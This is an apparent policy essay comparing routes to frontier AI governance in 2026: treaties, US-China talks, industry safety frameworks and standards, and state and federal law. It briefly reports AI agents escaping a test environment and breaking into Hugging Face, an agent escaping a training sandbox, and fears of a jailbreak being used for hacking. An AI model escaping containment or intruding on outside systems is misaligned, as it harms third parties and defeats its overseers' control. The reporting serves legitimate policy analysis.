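Inspection proposals usually follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they don't divert material into weapons. *International AI Institutions* asks whether an AI body would need a similar double mandate. It probably would, because a state with no frontier developer has little reason to admit inspectors unless it gets something in return, such as access to chips or models. The analogy fits chips better than models, because chips, like uranium, are scarce and can be counted, so inspectors can tell if any are missing.

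The same review warns that people who draw on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much has changed. States now tend to extend old institutions instead of founding new ones, and American policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A president can make a non-binding agreement without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, and the next president can drop it just as easily.

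A framework convention requires the least of its parties at the outset, and the Council of Europe already has one. Its parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and uphold principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equality. They must also assess risks throughout a system's life and give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides whether to impose one.

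Its exemptions cover most of what a treaty on frontier AI would be for:

- **Private firms.** The convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other firms, a state may apply the principles, as the EU has chosen to do, or take "other appropriate measures".
- **National security.** States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests.
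- **Defence.** Matters of national defence fall outside it altogether.
- **Research.** Systems not yet available for use are exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A developer privately training a dangerous model would therefore mostly escape the treaty's obligations, as would a ministry using that model to plan military strikes. States report on their own performance to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

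The convention is also not yet in force, more than two years after it opened for signature. Four more parties must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and then at least three months must pass. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before the spring of 2027.

Later protocols could in principle fill the gaps, which is the argument for starting with loose terms that many states can accept. But the founding membership makes this harder, much as Stix warned about new institutions generally. China took no part in the negotiations, and once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe can invite such a state to join only if every party agrees. A single government could therefore block China, whose membership matters most after that of the United States.

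### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The narrow bilateral design has made the most progress in 2026. It had precedents in 2024, when American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, began the new talks in New York on 20 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying the meeting was held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations. Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent said afterwards that the two sides wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

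During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments formalized this by agreeing to a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it an AI dialogue and puts the next round in November.

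The channel is still mostly an intention. EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert might make that mistake more likely if the receiving government thinks the sender is using it to disguise a deliberate act.

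Bessent's agenda for the November round of talks included sharing methods of testing advanced models, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control the technology. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the round as set for November and mentioned no outcome. Neither government appears to have announced a result from any separate session between officials.

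The summit did produce one promise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that competition over AI would not affect this. The promise goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and concerns one of the most serious dangers. But it is very hard to verify, because no satellite or inspector can see whether an officer considered a strike or simply approved a machine's suggestion. In the table's terms, *p* is close to zero, so the promise will hold only if each government wants humans in charge for its own reasons, which fortunately may be the case.

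Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel is used only after something has gone wrong. In a similar proposal to the Security Council, Amodei would begin with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify them, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, the easiest step because neither has to open anything to the other.

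### AI safety on a trade agenda

The existing trade channel gave officials a meeting within days, whereas a new institution might have taken years to arrange one. ifeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that an American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and the US Trade Representative already handled relations with China. This is an example of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, in which an existing institution is put to a new purpose.

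When one pair of officials handles both AI safety and chip controls, the two sides can also trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Roytburg reports that looser controls on American chips were among Xi's main requests in September, so a bargain in which China accepts inspection and gets better chips is at least imaginable.

But the same officials could instead relax chip controls in return for rare earths or farm purchases. Verification in treaty designs like MIRI's depends on knowing where the chips are. If chip access becomes a concession in a tariff deal, people who are not thinking about verification will decide where chips go. The AI talks might also lapse for reasons unrelated to AI if the trade truce fails. In September the leaders extended the truce by only two months, Wu reports, and its future now seems to rest on another summit in mid-December.

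The talks have so far continued despite some strain. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The presidents still met and discussed AI. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warmth between them but no settlement of the chip dispute.

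Handling AI through the trade channel meets two conditions for path dependence but lacks a third. The governments had an alternative, since diplomats and security officials, not trade negotiators, ran the Geneva talks of 2024. Their choice also depended on who happened to hold the China brief in Washington. But no mechanism would keep AI in the trade channel if it stopped being convenient. The dialogue is two months old and has no known staff or procedures, so little has been invested in it and few people would defend it. Moving it would be easy now but harder once officials have built a reporting system around the two finance and trade teams. The militaries are setting up their own crisis communications, under a memorandum that Wu also describes, and someone will eventually have to decide which line to use when an AI system attacks a power grid.

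A treaty would also depend on other earlier choices. Governments cannot compare test results unless each has a body able to test models. The United States has CAISI, although Leicht recalls that Washington nearly closed CAISI's predecessor by accident. Chip controls give the American government some knowledge of where advanced chips go, but they also encourage China to make its own. Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they are allowed to buy, while they tried to build a domestic supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If they catch up, a chip registry that relies on American sales records will miss a growing share of the world's computing power, and only China's cooperation could fill the gap.

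Secrecy may be the hardest of the earlier choices to reverse. Companies already keep quiet about the size of their training runs, and governments have begun to treat leading models as strategic assets. Leicht argues that this makes inspection politically difficult even where it is technically possible. Earlier agreements on civil technology mostly avoided sharing security secrets, but an AI treaty would require it, which would make it more like a disarmament treaty.

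### Has advance planning already failed?

Leicht argues more broadly that governments will not build serious international institutions for AI before a crisis forces them to. The United States can change how its own developers behave through its own laws, so it needs little from other countries. Washington would distrust countries that joined a Chinese-led effort, and smaller powers lack the leverage to constrain the United States or China. Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips, hardly any of them contested their placement. Leicht takes this as a sign that foreign ministries had not grasped what was at stake.

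Treaty negotiations may also be too slow. Negotiators who start with deepfakes and copyright may find two years later that their leaders care about jobs or weapons and no longer want the compromise. Leicht points to the EU's AI Act, which began as technical market regulation and almost failed once senior politicians took an interest. Leicht instead proposes preparing for reactive agreements, which are short, narrow texts that leaders could adopt in pieces at an emergency summit.

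The 2026 talks, which took place after Leicht wrote, support much of this argument. They are bilateral and transactional, and they followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, then agreed to an incident channel with China the same week. However, Leicht saw no shared awareness of the issue among governments, and two presidents have since discussed superintelligence in person, which weakens that part of the argument.

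The United States and China still distrust each other. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Bessent described American leadership in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, hours after returning from a summit that he counted as a success for cooperation. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Beijing would see a chip registry run by Washington as such an instrument. Inspection can replace trust only after both sides have agreed on inspectors, which requires some trust.

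The best reply to Leicht is an example from the same essay, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Leicht calls it a model of narrow, reactive governance and notes that even this agreement did not last. Its negotiators could assign the inspection of Iran's facilities to the IAEA, which had existed since 1957 and already had inspectors, laboratories and decades of practice. A reactive agreement on AI signed next year would have no such body. Someone would first have to define a reportable incident, work out how to count chips and train inspectors whom both governments would admit. MIRI's chip register could be one of Leicht's ready-made pieces, since a government could adopt it without accepting the ban on research. None of this work requires a treaty, and most of it would be useful even if no treaty were ever signed.

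## The case for industry-led governance

A few companies already do some of the groundwork for a treaty, such as testing models and working out what counts as an incident. People who favour industry-led governance would build on this work. They argue that developers have the relevant knowledge and can act quickly, and that firms in different countries can adopt one standard without waiting for ratification. Hemphill and Longstreet made this case in *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* (2023), but they also identified its main weakness, which is that private rules lack effective enforcement and so work only if firms have their own reasons to follow them.

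### The second-best argument

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend voluntary standards that firms, engineers and other interested groups write together, without claiming that this approach is ideal. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, quick and cheap to run, but the procedures that make a rule democratic also delay it, and the people who know most about AI often have a stake in it. The economist Harold Demsetz called it a fallacy to reject a real arrangement because it falls short of an imaginary one. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with regulation as governments practise it.

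Mueller and Yoo start with how a rule gets chosen. Nobody has to adopt a private standard, so a bad one can fail. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Dissatisfied participants can also leave a standards body. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, lost patience with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, and helped to found the World Wide Web Consortium. Their example of government failure is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device with built-in access for the police. A researcher found serious flaws in it, few people used it, and the government soon gave up. But private firms were also free to ignore the Clipper Chip, so the example supports voluntary adoption more than private authorship of standards.

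On expertise, Mueller and Yoo point out that new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000 a year in industry, which no agency can match. Even if government hired a few generalists, they would not be enough, because testing a driverless car has little in common with testing a medical diagnosis system. On speed, they note that EU officials had spent over a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a single use. Then ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to rework the draft.

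Setting standards quickly has its own dangers, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), backed by many governments, designed a complete set of network standards before engineers had tried them out. The standards were too complicated and lost to those of the IETF, which approved protocols only after engineers had shown them working. AI safety standards could fail in the same way and give only an illusion of safety. But waiting for proven methods leaves the public exposed.

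Mueller and Yoo's last argument is that a firm can follow a standard anywhere, whereas a government's commands usually apply only within its borders. They accept that governments could harmonise their rules more thoroughly by agreement, but doubt that rival powers would manage it.

The main weakness of this argument is that most of its examples concern technologies that have to connect to each other. Laptop makers adopt the common network standard without any pressure because a laptop that can't join the network is useless. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, distinguish such standards from those meant to stop one party's conduct from harming others, which firms usually adopt only for regulatory, reputational or commercial reasons. They remark that AI is not like a rail gauge. A model works just as well for the customer even if its developer skipped the biological-weapons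 tests.

Mueller and Yoo see the problem and answer it mainly with the threat of regulation. They argue that firms will accept strict standards if they expect something worse otherwise. Courts may also treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a firm that falsely advertises compliance. These are good reasons to comply, but they all come from the state. On this account, industry-led governance needs a government that can regulate and might do so. A federal law that overrode the states' AI rules without replacing them would therefore weaken industry-led governance.

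Mueller and Yoo's claim about information has also fared less well since they wrote. They find it hard to imagine developers "being caught off guard" by their own advances. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was better placed than any regulator to know what its models were doing, but according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

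### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework has four steps. The developer first names a dangerous capability and sets a threshold for it, such as giving a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. Staff then test the model, often with outside specialists, and must try hard to get its best performance, since a capable model may fail a test only because someone prompted it badly. If the model reaches the threshold, or comes so close that testers can't rule it out, the framework requires safeguards such as filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights. Finally, senior managers decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue training it.

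Anthropic followed these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its tests could not establish whether the model had passed the threshold for biological and similar weapons, so the company released it with the stricter safeguards, as a framework should require when a result is unclear.

The company that writes the framework also decides when it applies. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its framework's top tier, "critical", until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face episode may have reached that tier, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. OpenAI locked away the unreleased model, and Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did much of what the pledge called for but did not say the pledge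 was the reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pledge would bind the company next time.

### How a consensus standard comes about

ISO and its partner for electrical technology, the IEC, have been writing AI standards together since 2017. Each country takes part through a national standards body. A national body proposes a standard, and if enough others agree, a committee of experts drafts it. The national bodies then comment on the draft and vote. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process often takes about three years. A firm may then adopt the standard or pay an auditor to certify that it complies. It may also ignore the standard, unless a law or a customer requires compliance.

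"Consensus" in this setting means that no important group sustains its opposition, so it does not require unanimity. Mueller and Yoo imagine a body where civil society groups hold 15 per cent of the places and most of them object to a draft. The other 85 per cent could still declare a consensus if they had made a genuine effort to meet the objections. Requiring consensus within each class of participant would prevent this, but it would also give each class a veto and slow the work down.

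The argument that industry can act faster is much stronger for company policies than for formal standards, which can take three years to develop, a long time in AI. The European standards for the AI Act, for example, are late.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with international standards, using bias in language models as a case study. The interviewees respected the established standards bodies for their procedures and broad membership, but said few firms had adopted the international AI standards, except for ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage AI. There are no public figures on who uses which standard, so the claim about adoption rests on the interviewees' impressions. Bias may also be a harder subject for standards than most, because people disagree about what fairness is.

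They conclude that bodies such as ISO should keep to what they call "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand fairly well, and leave detailed specifications for the newest systems to more agile partners. This seems right, but it weakens Mueller and Yoo's case, because formal standards would cover the most worrying dangers of frontier models last.

One advantage ISO has over the Council of Europe's convention is that China is already a member. But members also bring their rivalries into standards bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a Wall Street Journal report about a leadership election at 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards. According to the report, delegates from other Chinese companies were expected to bring back proof that they had voted for Huawei's candidate.

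### The Frontier Model Forum and the limits of antitrust law

The agile partner might be the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as how to write and apply a safety framework, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. Because so few firms are at the frontier, a small club can cover much of it. But the Forum cannot fine a member or stop a release, and no Chinese developers joined.

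American antitrust law restricts what AI companies can agree among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreeing on a testing method is fairly safe, but agreeing to delay products or stay below a certain level of capability looks more like a cartel limiting its output, and good intentions may be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court would not accept the argument that competition is harmful as a defence.

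The antitrust law that Congress passed in the nineteenth century makes it legally risky for AI developers to agree on shared safety limits, the most ambitious kind of self-regulation. Congress could remove this obstacle by exempting safety agreements or by imposing the limits itself. Until it does, its early choice gives developers who want shared limits a reason to turn to the government.

Customers and insurers could supply some of the enforcement that the Forum lacks. When a few large buyers dominate a market, they can demand certification from every supplier. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because developers sell the same model to hospitals, banks and software firms, and no single buyer has enough influence. Insurers have a good precedent in electrical safety. American fire insurers helped to pay for the laboratory, now called UL, that began testing electrical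 equipment in the 1890s. They had enough data on fires to estimate what a safer product was worth. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophic AI failures, and one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

### The companies ask for limits

In 2026 leading developers began to ask publicly for rules that would bind them. In June Dario Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that government should treat frontier models more like aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Quartz reports that Anthropic's accompanying plan would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations,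 a tenth of California's threshold, if the developer also earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. When Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, it had 1,324 signatures from frontier companies, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain, so the labs want someone neutral to check that everyone has slowed at once. Treaty supporters make the same argument about states.

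In late November both companies became more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already given outside evaluators access like an employee's. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it has now also put off training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. The difference roughly indicates how much longer a developer will wait if its rivals have to wait too.

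OpenAI's plan starts from capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The yardstick would be perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity is the pretraining loss on another scale:

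perplexity = e^loss.

A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of 8, meaning its predictions of the next piece of text are on average as uncertain as an even choice among eight possibilities. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity for every lab's models. Labs would have to measure their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Kaplan's objection that the measure is easy to game would still apply.

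| Proposal | Whom it would bind, and to what | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan, June | Large frontier developers: outside tests, published results, security | The US government, which could block a release and impose penalties tied to revenue |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | Frontier developers: the same kind of tests, evaluators inside the company, limits on speed | The government, which could block risky training |
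| Anthropic's own steps, November | Anthropic: a 14-day wait and one delayed training run | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | Every lab that agrees: capability limits | Not specified |

OpenAI's proposal leaves out the most important details. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warns that it will be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree. Amodei's plans are clearer about enforcement, but they are proposals for legislation. If Congress passed them, the state would administer rules that industry had designed.

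### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that companies ask for rules because the rules would help them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. In November David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found an unfavorable reception outside the company. The charge draws on an economic theory, dating to a 1971 article by George Stigler, that firms obtain regulation and shape it in their own interest. A costly test, for example, hurts a small competitor more than a large one.

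Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this charge, since a start-up below them would have no obligations. Amodei would also confine the power to block a model to the four named dangers and add protection against political favouritism. A limit on pace is harder to defend against the charge, because if everyone has to slow down together, whoever is ahead when the limit begins is likely to stay ahead, and Anthropic's models are among the strongest. That advantage is a reason to examine where a limit falls, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

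Mueller and Yoo respond to the charge that large firms have an advantage in standards bodies because they can employ people just to follow drafts, while charities can't. They reply that the same firms also lobby legislatures and agencies, and cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public-interest groups did. They add that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build on models want different things and will check one another. That may be true of a body like ISO, but it is much less true of a forum whose members all develop frontier models.

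### How the route does on the five tests

Pledges cover the leading American developers well, but they bind only the firms that make them. Coverage is poor among other developers, including those in China, the second-largest source of notable models.

Outside checks on AI companies have improved in 2026 because Anthropic now has external evaluators working inside the company. The White House has encouraged similar steps elsewhere. But the evaluators can stay only as long as Anthropic consents, and nobody outside OpenAI could establish whether the July break-in had reached OpenAI's "critical" tier.

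Industry-led governance is weakest on enforcement. Unless a statute such as California's SB 53 has made a company's framework a legal duty, a company that breaks it risks only its reputation, the loss of some staff and perhaps a complaint that it misled the public. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can promote safety. He says that when recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection.

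Firms can easily revise their own commitments, and some have done so to loosen them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while others continued. Yet both companies later held back when their commitments did not require it. Anthropic delayed a model, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The companies made larger voluntary sacrifices even as their written commitments weakened, which is better than the reverse but leaves the public relying on the judgement of whoever runs each company at the time.

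Acceptance depends partly on whether outsiders can take part. ISO gives independent experts and civil society groups no direct vote, and reading ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have endorsed the view that the industry lacks the tools to slow down together and needs a government's help to build them.

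## The case for building regulation step by step in national law

The case for national law begins with enforcement, because only a government can make an unwilling developer comply. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" turned to a government for this reason. A company can dismiss its outside evaluators, but not a regulator or a court. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said "No industry gets to police itself" when she and two colleagues outlined a federal AI safety law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

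People who want to build the law step by step also argue that nobody knows enough about advanced AI to write a complete code for it, so a legislature should start with a narrow duty, see what happens, and then fix or extend it. They add that a narrow law is easy to replace if it turns out badly.

### Learning by regulating

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that even a modest law may be worth passing early. AI could have very serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two. Regulators may then have to intervene heavily, and in the United States only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional position to do it. But an agency can't learn complex regulation in a few months. Congress should therefore give an agency real work now, so that it has trained people and working procedures by the time it has to do harder work.

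This argument is persuasive about timing, but it assumes that the practice an agency gains will be relevant. An agency that spends two years checking whether companies have filed their documents may learn little beyond how to check documents. Bullock also concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would be in charge, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

Colorado has already corrected an AI law. In 2024 it passed a broad statute against discrimination by algorithms, which many businesses opposed. Legislators postponed it and later replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Few firms can have built much around a law that legislators kept postponing, so it was easy to replace. It would have been just as easy to replace if it had been an excellent law. A small law is as easy to weaken as to repair, and which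 happens depends largely on who asks for the change.

### How the states took the lead

American states can legislate for the health and safety of their residents without federal approval, while federal statutes are hard to pass. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and members of the Congress elected in 2024 disagreed about what to require of AI developers and whether states could require more. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In California, New York and Illinois, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, so a bill's sponsor there had to bargain mainly with colleagues and industry.

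On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state frontier-safety laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which calls the laws "the three strongest" of their kind in the country. They are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, in terms that Bullock finds substantially identical.

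Later laws seem to fix weaknesses in earlier ones. Under California's law, a company can comply with a document that contains very little detail. Bullock cites Elon Musk's company xAI, whose framework describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. New York gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules. This could in theory close the gap, but a state financial regulator may struggle to use that power on software firms in California.

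Illinois added independent audits, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the statute requires only "generally accepted" standards in a field that has hardly any. Auditors will be tempted to compete by causing their clients the least trouble. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would address this by having CAISI, the federal body that tests models, license auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also copies some of its transparency clauses almost word for word from SB 53.

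The state laws have been useful drafts for a federal one, but it is less clear that anyone has learned much from applying them. SB 53 had been in force for just over five months when Bullock assessed it, and Illinois's audit rules had not yet taken effect. Legislators could see the gaps by reading the text, which is easier than learning from how the laws work in practice, as supporters have in mind, but probably less reliable.

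The state experiments also cover a narrow range of rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that modest ones resembling existing industry practice passed. The states are therefore gaining experience with duties that the leading developers had mostly accepted already, but not with any rule that makes a developer stop.

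Even the sponsors of the three laws, who have done most to make this route work, doubt that legislation can keep up. In their September statement, they asked the AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They added that such an agreement would not replace legislation.

### Attempts to override the states

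Congress can preempt state law, but a president can't do so by executive order. House Republicans first tried preemption in 2025 with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, which Bullock says would have put "essentially nothing" in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

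President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome. It also directed officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on that list and to draft a preemption law for Congress. None of this cancelled a state law, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. The pressure may have worked better on bills that had not yet passed. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes David Stauss, a privacy specialist, who says the administration helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida.

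Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, their control of zoning, and decisions about their own use of AI. The White House's argument is reasonable, because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. One state's rule about training therefore becomes a rule for the whole country, including people who had no vote on it.

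Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes an economic case against a patchwork of state rules, arguing that the United States has tried this with other digital technologies and found it "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". For frontier safety, these problems are so far mostly a forecast, since the three main laws require developers to disclose nearly the same information. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would give companies one rulebook while keeping the states' work.

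Opponents of preemption care most about the laws that states have not yet written. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum. If Congress is as slow to amend a law as it is to pass one, step-by-step regulation at the national level could stop after the first law.

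### Federal control without a new statute

The executive branch began to control frontier releases in June 2026 without waiting for Congress. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of AI models before their wider release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains how it works. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark and decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer of a designated model then gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say when everyone else gets the model. An earlier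 draft had allowed 90 days for government access, but Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully, using its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Officials had already asked the company to hold back the release, without success. They seem to have worried about a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, that could let outsiders use the model for hacking.

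Next, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July. A week later the administration approved a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but they did not publish it. The Information reported in early November that they were still refusing to publish it.

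The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning developers need government approval in practice although no statute requires a licence. It argues that the steps created this system cumulatively, rather than any one step doing so alone. After 12 June every developer knew what might happen to a company that refused a request, so the next request didn't need a threat. Bullock and Transformer reach much the same view from quite different politics.

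The evidence for a licensing system consists of two cases. Anthropic's customers lost two models for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval of its full launch. But companies can start asking permission even if officials refuse few licences. The evidence cannot establish what standard a model has to meet, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and the framework is secret.

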